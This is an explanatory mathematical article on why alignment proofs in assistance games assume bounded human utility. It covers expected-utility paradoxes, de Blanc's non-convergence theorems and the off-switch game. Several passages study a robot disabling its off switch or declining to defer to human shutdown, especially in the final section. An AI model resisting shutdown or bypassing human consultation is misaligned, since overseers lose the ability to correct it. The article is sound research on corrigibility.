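# Bounded utility in assistance games: why alignment proofs put limits on the human's utility

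## Human utility, robot reward and what a bound means

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a robot that work toward the human's goal when only the human knows what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal version of the value alignment problem, which is how to build a machine that pursues what people want even though they are bad at writing it down. Researchers still call the game by the paper's title or its abbreviation, CIRL. The model is appealing because a robot that is unsure of the human's goal has a reason to watch her, ask her questions and accept correction.

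Researchers have proved, under various conditions, that such a robot will let the human switch it off, that it will learn what she wants, or that the pair will do nearly as well as they could have. Most of these proofs assume bounded utility, meaning a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be for her. This assumption is sufficient for the proofs, but a weaker one would often be enough.

### Utility and expected utility

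A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

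The choice depends on more than the order of the numbers. If they are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The change means that she minds carrying the umbrella more. In the original version, 5 is halfway between worst and best, so carrying the umbrella is exactly as good to her as a 50% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. In the altered version, 4 is a third of the way up, so carrying it is only as good as a one-in-three chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Leaving the umbrella gives her a 40% chance of the best outcome, so taking it is better in the original version and leaving it is better in the altered one.

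Decision theorists measure utility with gambles of this kind. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states it for finitely many outcomes. The theorem places four conditions on a person's preferences: she can compare any two gambles; her preferences do not form a cycle; a component that two gambles share makes no difference to her choice between them; and for any bad, middling and good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as good to her as the middling one. The last condition is called continuity. If her preferences meet all four, some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility.

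### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters θ, each of which describes one thing the human might want. In a coding task, to take an example from *AssistanceZero* (2025), θ could be the set of tests that a program should pass.
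- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for one step, a real number that both players receive.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. Later papers vary the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), for instance, the human moves first and the robot responds. In every version, the aim is to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, and the robot has no separate objective. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that learns from someone's morning behaviour that she wants coffee should not come to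 want coffee itself.

The robot cannot see θ, so it cannot maximise the human's utility directly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual answer, which is that the best the robot can do is to maximise expected value under its current belief, a probability for each possible θ. The robot is uncertain about θ as the walker was about the weather. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so this belief is all the robot needs to carry forward from the past.

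Their example of a robot that makes office supplies illustrates this averaging. The human values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If it gives equal probability to θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, 90 paperclips are worth either 81 or 9, an average of 45, and 90 staples have the same average. Making 50 of each is worth 50 in both cases, so the robot does that. It would do the same if it gave θ = 0.9 a probability of 52%, even though its best guess would then be that the human strongly prefers paperclips. It switches to paperclips alone only when its average estimate of θ exceeds 5/9. In longer games, the robot also counts the value of what it could learn.

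The average is only as reliable as the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fisac describe a human and a robot who together build one of two shapes out of blocks. Their baseline robot interprets the human's moves as if she were working alone, and the move that best fits her shape also fits the other one. If this robot initially assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to the wrong shape, nothing she does will stop it from completing that shape. Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it.

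### Bounds

A utility function is bounded above if there is a number M that no outcome's utility exceeds, and bounded below if there is a number m that no outcome's utility falls below. A function with both bounds is called bounded, and M − m is its range. A function can lack an upper bound without giving any outcome infinite utility. For example, if utility is the number of paperclips in the world, every outcome has finite utility, but there is no highest possible utility. This function is still bounded below by zero.

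The size of M has no meaning by itself, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller whose utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 changes them to 1, 4 and 5, and Bangkok is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Any bounded utility u with a range above zero can likewise be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 with the formula (u − m)/(M − m), so a utility capped at a million and one capped at 1 may describe the same person. No such rescaling can fit an unbounded utility into that interval. A curve that flattens out could, but it would change the person's preferences between gambles.

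So a bound is a claim about what someone prefers. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. If utility is proportional to years, each swap multiplies expected utility by 9.99, so the person keeps swapping. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

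Now suppose the person's utility is bounded, say t/(t + 10) for t extra years, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first four swaps are still worth making, and they lead to a ticket for 10,000 years that works with probability 0.996. The fifth swap is not worth making, because 10,000 years already has utility 0.9990 and 100,000 years has 0.9999, too small a gain to justify another 0.1% risk. One certain year has utility 1/11, so this person would never give it up for a chance of less than 1 in 11 at any prize, however large.

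Beckstead and Thomas show that the connection is exact for anyone who maximises expected value. If utility is measured from a baseline of 0, a chance p of a prize y beats a sure x when u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. If utility has no upper bound, some finite prize always meets this condition, however small p is. If utility has an upper bound M, no prize meets it once p falls below u(x)/M. Similarly, if utility has a lower bound, then for any given sure loss, some risk of disaster is too small to be worth taking that loss to remove, however bad the disaster.

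Continuity, from the theorem above, is a weaker condition than an upper bound. It requires that, for each prize, some chance of winning is too small to justify the risk, and that chance may shrink as the prizes grow. An upper bound requires a single chance that is too small to justify the risk, however large the prize.

Rescaling needs more care in an assistance game than in ordinary decision theory, because the robot averages over many possible utility functions. In the office supplies example, tripling all the rewards under θ = 0.9 and leaving those under θ = 0.1 alone would not change what a human of either type chooses. But ninety paperclips would now average 126 for the robot and fifty of each only 100, so the robot would stop hedging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, preferences alone do not fix a common unit of utility for two people. The same is true of two hypotheses about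 one person, so rescaling the rewards under each θ separately to run from 0 to 1 is a choice about how much each hypothesis counts. Using one multiplier for every θ is harmless, but fitting all the rewards into that scale this way requires bounds that hold across the whole of Θ.

### Reward for a step and return for a history

In a game of many steps, the reward is the score for a single step. The outcome is the whole history of play, and its utility is the return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Usage differs between papers. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the score for a step "utility" to avoid confusion with R, the robot. The distinction matters because a limit on each reward does not always limit the sum.

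If γ is below 1, a bounded reward gives a bounded return. When no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, the absolute value of the return is at most R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max/(1 − γ). This limit is 10 times R_max for γ = 0.9 and 100 times R_max for γ = 0.99, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the robot more far-sighted makes the possible range of utility ten times larger, even if the reward stays the same. At γ = 1, there is no limit if the game can go on forever. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the simplest case, in which a reward of +1 at every step adds up to infinity. If the game must end after N steps, the limit is N times R_max.

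The 2016 definition of the game allows γ = 1 and lets the reward be any real number, so utility in an assistance game need not be bounded. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis requires γ to be below 1, which guarantees a bound only if the rewards are bounded too. Unbounded rewards can still have a finite discounted sum if they grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them. If the reward starts at 1 and grows by 5% a step, the return is about 18 at γ = 0.9 and infinite at γ = 0.99.

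Shifting rewards can also cause a problem that shifting returns does not. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return and changes no preference. In a task that can end, a case the textbook chapter leaves as an exercise, the same shift can change preferences. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 for each step until it gets out. Adding 1 to each reward brings the rewards onto the scale 0 to 1, but every way out then earns 0, so the robot has no reason to leave quickly or at all. Anyone who wants utilities between 0 and 1 in a game that one of the players can end, such as the off-switch game, should therefore rescale the return instead of the individual rewards.

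### When the bound comes free, and when it is too much

Many papers never mention a bound because their examples are already bounded. A finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst member. If the states, actions and possible θ are finite in number, there is a largest reward, and with γ below 1 the return is bounded too. Fisac and colleagues restrict their analysis to finite sets of states and objectives to keep the computation tractable and the exposition clear. In their cooking example, the human wants one of several recipes, and the team scores only if it cooks the right one. The expected value is then the probability of success, so the utility runs from 0 to 1 without any rescaling.

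Other papers state the assumption explicitly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. It gives both players learning procedures that together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall. Over T rounds the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If rewards ran from 0 to 1,000, the shortfall would be a thousand times larger, and with no upper limit, the loss from one bad round could exceed any figure fixed in advance.

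What the 63% means also depends on which outcome scores zero. If a catastrophe scores 0 and every ordinary outcome scores between 0.9 and 1, a pair could meet the 63% standard even if more than a third of its rounds ended in catastrophe. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, and most computer scientists think they are not.

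A model can work without the bound. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the robot's prior over the human's utility function is a Gaussian process, so the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve. No M covers every utility function that this robot considers possible. But the tails of a bell curve thin out so fast that the average utility of each outcome is finite (the utility is integrable), and the robot needs a finite average to compare its options.

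## When expected utility has no value to maximise

A robot that maximises expected utility ranks its options by their average utility, so those averages have to exist. They always do when there are finitely many outcomes. When there are infinitely many, the sum that defines an average can grow without limit, or its total can depend on the order of the terms. Bounded utility prevents both problems.

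### The St. Petersburg game

The standard example goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the modern version, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and the player wins a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility, where n is the number of tosses. Heads on the first toss has probability 1/2 and wins 2, so it adds 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the expected utility. Heads on the second toss adds 1/4 × 4 = 1, heads on the third adds 1/8 × 8 = 1, and so on. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit, even though every prize is finite and the player wins no more than 4 three times out of four.

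Bernoulli's prizes were money, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramér pointed out that people value extra money less the more they have. If the value of money is its square root, then Cramér's version of the game, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, is worth about 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger observed in 1934 that larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. For example, if the game pays 4ⁿ coins, each prize is worth 2ⁿ in utility to Cramér's player.

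Larger prizes can make the game's expected utility infinite unless utility has a ceiling. Cramér had also suggested a ceiling, since he thought twenty million coins were worth no more than ten million. Suppose utility cannot exceed 2ᵐ. The first m possible results still add 1 each, and all the longer runs together add 2ᵐ × 1/2ᵐ = 1, so the game is worth m + 1. With a ceiling of 2²⁰, or about a million, the game is worth 21.

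The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that nobody could honestly offer this game, because no bank is large enough to cover the prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that if a player gives any probability above zero to the offer being genuine, the expected utility is still infinite, because a trillionth of infinity is infinity. A robot can face the same problem without being offered the game, as long as it gives some small probability to an action having consequences distributed like the prizes. An action with a one in a trillion chance of starting the game then has the same infinite expected utility as an action that is certain to start it, so the robot cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

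The robot could ignore tiny probabilities, an approach the naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777. He set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. One objection is that every order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so Buffon's rule would dismiss them all, although one is bound to occur. A robot that followed the rule would also give no weight to a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone. Nicholas Smith defends a version in which the threshold varies from decision to decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, Smith's version only permits people to ignore small probabilities, so someone who counted them all and paid a fortune to play would not violate it.

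### A sum that depends on its order

When losses can be as large as gains, the expected utility may not even be infinite. Harris Nover and Hájek showed this in 2004 with what they called the Pasadena game. The coin is the same, but if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n, and if n is even, the player loses 2ⁿ/n. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

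which approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Now take the same terms but count two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − ….

Combining each gain with the loss right after it turns 1 − 1/2 into 1/2 and 1/3 − 1/6 into 1/6. The sum becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is exactly half of the original sum, or about 0.35, even though it still includes every gain and loss.

Reordering the terms can produce any total because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach any target, one can add gains until the total passes it, then losses until the total falls below it, and so on forever. Neither kind runs out, and the terms shrink, so the total closes in on the target. Nover and Hájek imagine that someone has written the payoffs on cards, drops them and picks them up in a different order. The game has not changed, so its value should not change either.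 Unlike coin tosses, a robot's hypotheses about what a human wants have no natural order.

Kenny Easwaran has argued for ln 2 on other grounds. If someone fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, the average payoff per play is almost certain to be close to ln 2. This gives a gambler who will play many times a reason to use ln 2, but it is less useful to a robot that is uncertain about one person's utility function, because the assistance game draws θ only once.

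The usual remedy is to require the utility to be integrable, meaning that its average absolute value is finite. Gains and losses then both have finite totals, so the order of addition makes no difference.

### The only guarantee that covers every belief

A utility function has a finite expectation under every probability distribution if and only if it is bounded (leaving aside functions too irregular to average).

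If no outcome's utility exceeds K in absolute value, the average absolute value cannot exceed K either, whatever the probabilities. If utility has no upper bound, then for every n, some outcome xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If x₁ has a probability of 1/2, x₂ a probability of 1/4, x₃ a probability of 1/8 and so on, the probabilities add up to 1, and each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. If utility has no lower bound, the same construction with utilities of −2ⁿ or less gives an expected utility of minus infinity.

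Given an unbounded utility function, the proof constructs a probability distribution under which expected utility has no value to maximise. For someone with different beliefs, the same function may still have an expected value. Without a bound, any guarantee that expected utility has a value must therefore depend on both the utility function and the beliefs.

Bounding utility on only one side gives a weaker guarantee. If utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, the positive terms in the expectation have a finite sum, so the expected utility is either finite or minus infinity, regardless of the order of the terms.

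The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition implies bounded utility holds only if the condition covers gambles like the St. Petersburg game. If utility were unbounded, that game's utility would have to be higher than every number, which continuity does not allow. If every gamble has finitely many outcomes, as in the theorem stated earlier, continuity allows unbounded utility.

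### Beliefs that cover every computable world

The distribution in that proof is contrived, and a robot might never hold such beliefs. But *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) showed that a well-known way of forming beliefs has the same effect. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a generally intelligent agent, uses this method. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. The method is attractive because it never rules out a computable hypothesis in advance.

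De Blanc models the environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent enters a number, and its utility depends on the output. It has tried finitely many inputs and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. Some positive computable function must lie below these probabilities, which need not be computable. De Blanc proved that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried input does not converge. Bounded utility always has a finite expectation, so under such beliefs a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

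A short program can produce a very large number. If a hypothesis with a program of L bits has a probability of about 1/2ᴸ, then 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Suppose those 20 bits are enough to add one more exponent to a tower of tens, which raises the payoff from 10¹⁰, or ten billion, to 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The product of payoff and probability then grows enormously, and the next 20 bits make it grow far more.

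A prior that penalised length more harshly could keep up with towers of tens. De Blanc's proof covers harsher penalties too, as long as a computer could calculate them. It runs as follows:

- Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs produces on the untried input. De Blanc shows that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often, much like the Busy Beaver numbers, a famous sequence that grows too fast for any computer to calculate.
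- From each program, build a hypothesis that reproduces all the data so far and, on the new input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's number.
- Building it takes only a routine addition to the program, so a computable formula gives a floor for the hypothesis's probability.
- One divided by that floor is also computable, so B overtakes it infinitely often. Each time it does, there is a hypothesis whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

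A later paper, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent and the environment take turns, and utility depends on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions. The theorem applies if some program can compute a lower bound on a sequence's utility from the beginning of the sequence, and these lower bounds can be arbitrarily high. The expected utility of every policy, or complete plan of action, is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. These results hold after any finite amount of experience, provided that utility is still unbounded over the futures that remain possible.

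Mark Colyvan has proposed a decision rule that compares two options by adding up the differences between them outcome by outcome. It correctly prefers a St. Petersburg game with 1 added to every prize to the original game. The rule would also cancel the environments in this proof, which deliver their utility regardless of what the agent does, but it still does not let the agent compare its actions. Some slightly longer programs deliver the utility only if the agent's next action is a, and others only if it is b. The differences between a and b then include infinitely many large positive terms and infinitely many large negative ones.

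De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. One is a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions, though de Blanc suspects that the argument extends to some of these functions too. This would not help much in the 2016 assistance game, where the robot sees the whole state, so for any given θ the return depends only on what the robot observes. Another is an uncomputable utility function. If the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. It is hard to see why a person would have that utility function, and a robot could not calculate it.

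A smaller set of hypotheses would also work, and the assistance game uses one by assuming that both players know T, the probabilities of each next state. A robot outside the model would have to learn T, and its designers would need a reason to exclude some computable worlds. De Blanc's remaining suggestion, which the paper calls perhaps the simplest, is to bound the utility function.

### A finite value for every option, but no best one

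Even if every option has a finite expected utility, there may be no best option. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function of its whole history of actions and perceptions instead of a sum of rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity here, unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, means that as n grows, the utilities of the best and worst ways to continue the first n steps of a history both approach the utility of the history itself. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because everything after the first n steps can change it by at most γⁿR_max/(1 − γ).

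In their example of a problem with no optimal policy, an agent gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Utility always lies between 0 and 1, so every expectation is finite. But acting one step later is always better, and never acting gives utility 0. The utility function is not continuous, because waiting forever has utility 0, while histories that match it for any finite number of steps can have utility close to 1. Discounting restores an optimum by reducing the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best time to act is step 4.

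So a bound does not imply continuity, but continuity does imply a bound when each step has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, as in Wyeth and Hutter's setting. If utility had no upper limit, there would be at least one first step after which it still had no upper limit, then a second such step, and so on. Together these steps make up an infinite history. At every point in that history, the possible continuations have no upper limit on their utility, so their utilities never all get close to the finite utility of the history itself. An unbounded utility function therefore cannot be continuous in this sense, and Wyeth and Hutter's result does not conflict with de Blanc's.

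The same paper shows a case where a lower bound matters on its own. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions, because a program can run forever without producing its next output, and no algorithm can identify all such programs. One interpretation is that the agent might die at that point. Wyeth and Hutter propose instead that the agent does not know what happens next, and they examine a cautious rule that gives the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. They prove their main results about this rule for utility functions that are never negative. Without a lower bound, the worst continuation might be arbitrarily bad, and a single hypothesis that could stop making predictions might bring an option's value down to minus infinity.

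### The robot's planning problem

Whether a best policy exists matters because a central theorem about the assistance game guarantees one. The theorem relies on *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which shows how to treat several decision-makers with different information as one. In its construction, an imaginary coordinator knows only the information that all the decision-makers share, and gives each of them a rule for choosing actions based on their private information.

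In an assistance game, the human's only private information is θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human. In the office supplies example, the human first makes two items herself. Her rule might be to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot starts with a uniform belief about θ and she makes two staples, it learns that θ is below 1/3, and its average estimate of θ becomes 1/6.

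Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this turns the game into a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. Its states are pairs of s and θ, and for each pair of strategies in the game there is a coordinator's strategy with the same return. The usual way to solve such a problem is to compute a value for each state s and belief b:

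V(s, b) = max E[R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γV(s′, b′)]

The maximum is over the coordinator's choices, and s′ and b′ are the next state and belief. The average is over every θ the robot considers possible. If the average of R is infinite for two choices, the equation cannot rank them, and if it is undefined, the equation has no meaning. Choosing the best strategy therefore requires finite averages, but translating strategies between the game and the POMDP does not, since matching strategies lead to the same histories.

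The 2016 paper's definition does not guarantee this. It allows γ = 1 and any real number as a reward, lets S and Θ be infinite, and does not require the average of R under P₀ to be finite. The paper states that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies, which is false if taken literally. Wyeth and Hutter's example becomes a counterexample, even with bounded reward, if the state records the time, the human's actions have no effect and γ = 1. The result holds if the states, actions and reward parameters are finite in number and γ is below 1.

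Expected utility is finite in the paper's own experiment. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the weights are the components of θ, each with a uniform prior from −1 to 1. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, the reward for a step never exceeds 10 in absolute value. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, so the total reward is also bounded.

Utility does not always need both an upper and a lower bound. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026), which deals with planning without hidden state, gives conditions under which an optimal policy exists even though costs have no upper limit. One condition is that costs have a lower limit, which in terms of reward means that only the human's losses may be unlimited. The robot can then reject any option with an expected utility of minus infinity, provided that some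 other option, such as switching itself off, has a finite value.

### Unbounded utility with thin tails

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has given the main reply to these arguments. He holds that the problem is utility that is not integrable under the agent's own probabilities, and that unbounded utility is harmless as long as extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough. He does not, however, favour unbounded utility.

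*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates the robot's incentive to defer when its belief about the utility of an action is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Utility then has no limit, but its expectation is μ, and if μ is 0, its average absolute value is about 0.8σ. The incentive to defer is the difference between two expectations, so it would be undefined if both were infinite, but with a Gaussian belief both are finite.

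In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least a given amount halves when the amount doubles. With a Gaussian belief centred on zero, the chance of exceeding 4σ is about 700 times smaller than the chance of exceeding 2σ, and the chance of exceeding 8σ is about 50 billion times smaller again. Integrability allows a much slower decline. If the chance that utility exceeds t in absolute value falls like 1/t², the tail is heavy but the average is finite. If it falls like 1/t, as in the St. Petersburg game, the average is infinite.

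Garrabrant also points out that integrable beliefs stay integrable under ordinary reasoning. A mixture of finitely many integrable beliefs is integrable. Updating an integrable belief on an observation that had positive probability p also gives an integrable belief, because the update multiplies the average absolute value by at most 1/p. A robot that starts with an integrable prior will therefore still have integrable beliefs after finitely many such observations.

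The difficulty is in choosing the prior, because a mixture of infinitely many integrable beliefs may not be integrable. Suppose the robot is unsure how much is at stake for the human. With probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the utility of an action is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2ⁿ. The expected utility is 0 under each hypothesis. But each hypothesis adds about 1/2ⁿ × 0.8 × 2ⁿ = 0.8 to the average absolute value, which is therefore infinite. The expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, so the action's expected utility is undefined. If the probability of each hypothesis were 3/4ⁿ instead, the average absolute value would be about 2.4 and the expected utility would be defined.

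Uncertainty about human values does not by itself favour 3/4ⁿ over 1/2ⁿ, so the designer has to choose. If the robot gives even a one in a trillion chance to the 1/2ⁿ version being right, contagion makes its overall belief non-integrable. The designer therefore has to be certain that extreme stakes are rare enough, or else limit the stakes, which amounts to bounding utility if the limit covers every outcome and every θ.

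Watching the human may not help. Rescaling all her utilities changes none of her choices, so if she is perfectly rational, the robot can't learn the overall scale of her utilities from what she chooses. In some models, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A robot using such a model could treat her inconsistent choices as evidence of low stakes, but it would treat consistent ones as evidence of high stakes.

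A designer could also make extreme hypotheses unlikely by dividing the probability of each one by the largest payoff it allows and excluding any that allow unlimited payoffs. De Blanc's theorems do not apply to such a prior, because no computable function can stay below probabilities that shrink as fast as the payoffs grow. But the robot's beliefs about the world would then depend on the human's values. It would consider a theory of physics less likely because the theory allowed for more of what she wants, and it would have to revise its beliefs about physics if her wants changed.

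Paul Christiano and the philosopher Vann McGee have argued that unbounded preferences are also incoherent, which would be a problem even for a robot that never faced a St. Petersburg game. Garrabrant replies to such arguments by restricting the gambles over which an agent must have preferences. The robot would start from one prior and consider only the beliefs it could reach with finitely many bits of evidence. An unbounded utility function can have a finite expected value under all of those beliefs, but by de Blanc's theorem a computable one cannot if the prior is AIXI's.

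## The proof that the robot defers, and where each bound enters

A robot that pursues a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to test whether a robot in an assistance game has the same reason. They proved that if the human never makes a mistake, the robot defers to her and lets her decide whether to switch it off. Their theorem does not mention a bound on her utility, but the proof subtracts one expected utility from another, which works only if they are finite. When she can make mistakes, the most extreme outcomes that the robot considers possible can determine whether it defers.

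### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room, and it moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive U if the action happens and 0 if the robot ends up off, where U is how much better or worse the action is for the human than having the robot off. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

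A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the robot off when U is negative. Let U⁺ be the size of the gain, which is U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. Let U⁻ be the size of the loss, which is −U if U is negative and 0 otherwise. The theorem then takes four steps:

- Deferring gives her the gain if there is one and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is E[U⁺].
- Acting at once gives her the gains and the losses alike, so its expected utility is E[U⁺] − E[U⁻].
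- Switching off is worth 0.
- The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the better of the other two: Δ = E[U⁺] − max(E[U⁺] − E[U⁻], 0) = min(E[U⁻], E[U⁺]).

Deferring avoids the expected loss to the human from acting and keeps the expected gain that she would miss if the robot switched itself off. Neither amount can be negative, so deferring is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss, even if it is 99% sure that she would approve.

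*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, does not know whether Alice would like an expensive hotel, and considers every utility from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking has an expected utility of 10. Alice has a 60% chance of gaining, by 30 on average, so E[U⁺] = 0.6 × 30 = 18. She has a 40% chance of losing, by 20 on average, so E[U⁻] = 0.4 × 20 = 8. Deferring is worth 18, which is min(8, 18) = 8 more than booking, as the formula gives.

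The argument works only if Alice's answer depends on U. If she approved 70% of all proposals regardless of the hotel, deferring would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Rob would do better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch used this way to lightning, which the robot has no reason to stay exposed to.

The fourth step cancels E[U⁺] by subtraction, which is valid only if E[U⁺] is finite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the step as "a little manipulation" and do not state this condition. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) does state it, in a proof that Δ stays the same when every gain and loss switches sign, "provided the relevant expectations exist". A bound on utility guarantees that these expectations exist for every belief, whereas an unbounded utility may be integrable under some beliefs and not others.

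### Infinite gains and infinite losses

The 2016 paper does not work out what happens when an expectation is infinite, but the answer follows from the values above. The table below starts with the hotel example, then makes the expected gain, the expected loss or both infinite. Rob could hold such a belief by assigning a tiny probability to prizes or penalties distributed like those in the St. Petersburg game.

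| Rob's belief | Book at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect Alice | Defer to an Alice who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 0 | 18 | 15.4 |
| Infinite expected gain | infinite | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Infinite expected loss | minus infinity | 0 | 18 | minus infinity |
| Both | undefined | 0 | infinite | undefined |

When the expected gain is infinite, booking and deferring both have infinite expected utility, so they tie even if Alice never makes a mistake. Yet deferring has the same result as booking when she would like the hotel, and it spares her a loss when she would not, which is worth 8 on average. A robot could account for this advantage with Colyvan's rule, which adds up the differences between the options outcome by outcome. But if Alice sometimes refuses a hotel that she would have liked, the same rule ranks booking infinitely higher,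 however rare her mistakes are.

The theorem still holds when the expected loss is infinite, as long as Alice is perfect. Booking is worth minus infinity, but deferring is still worth 18 because she blocks every bad booking. If she has even a one in a trillion chance of approving a bad booking, no matter how bad it is, deferring is also worth minus infinity and Rob switches itself off. If she can err in this way and the expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, switching off is the only option with a defined expected utility.

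The robot may therefore have no reason to consult the human if utility has no upper bound, and it may refuse to do anything if utility has no lower bound. The upper bound matters more for safety, which is perhaps surprising because it limits only how good things can get.

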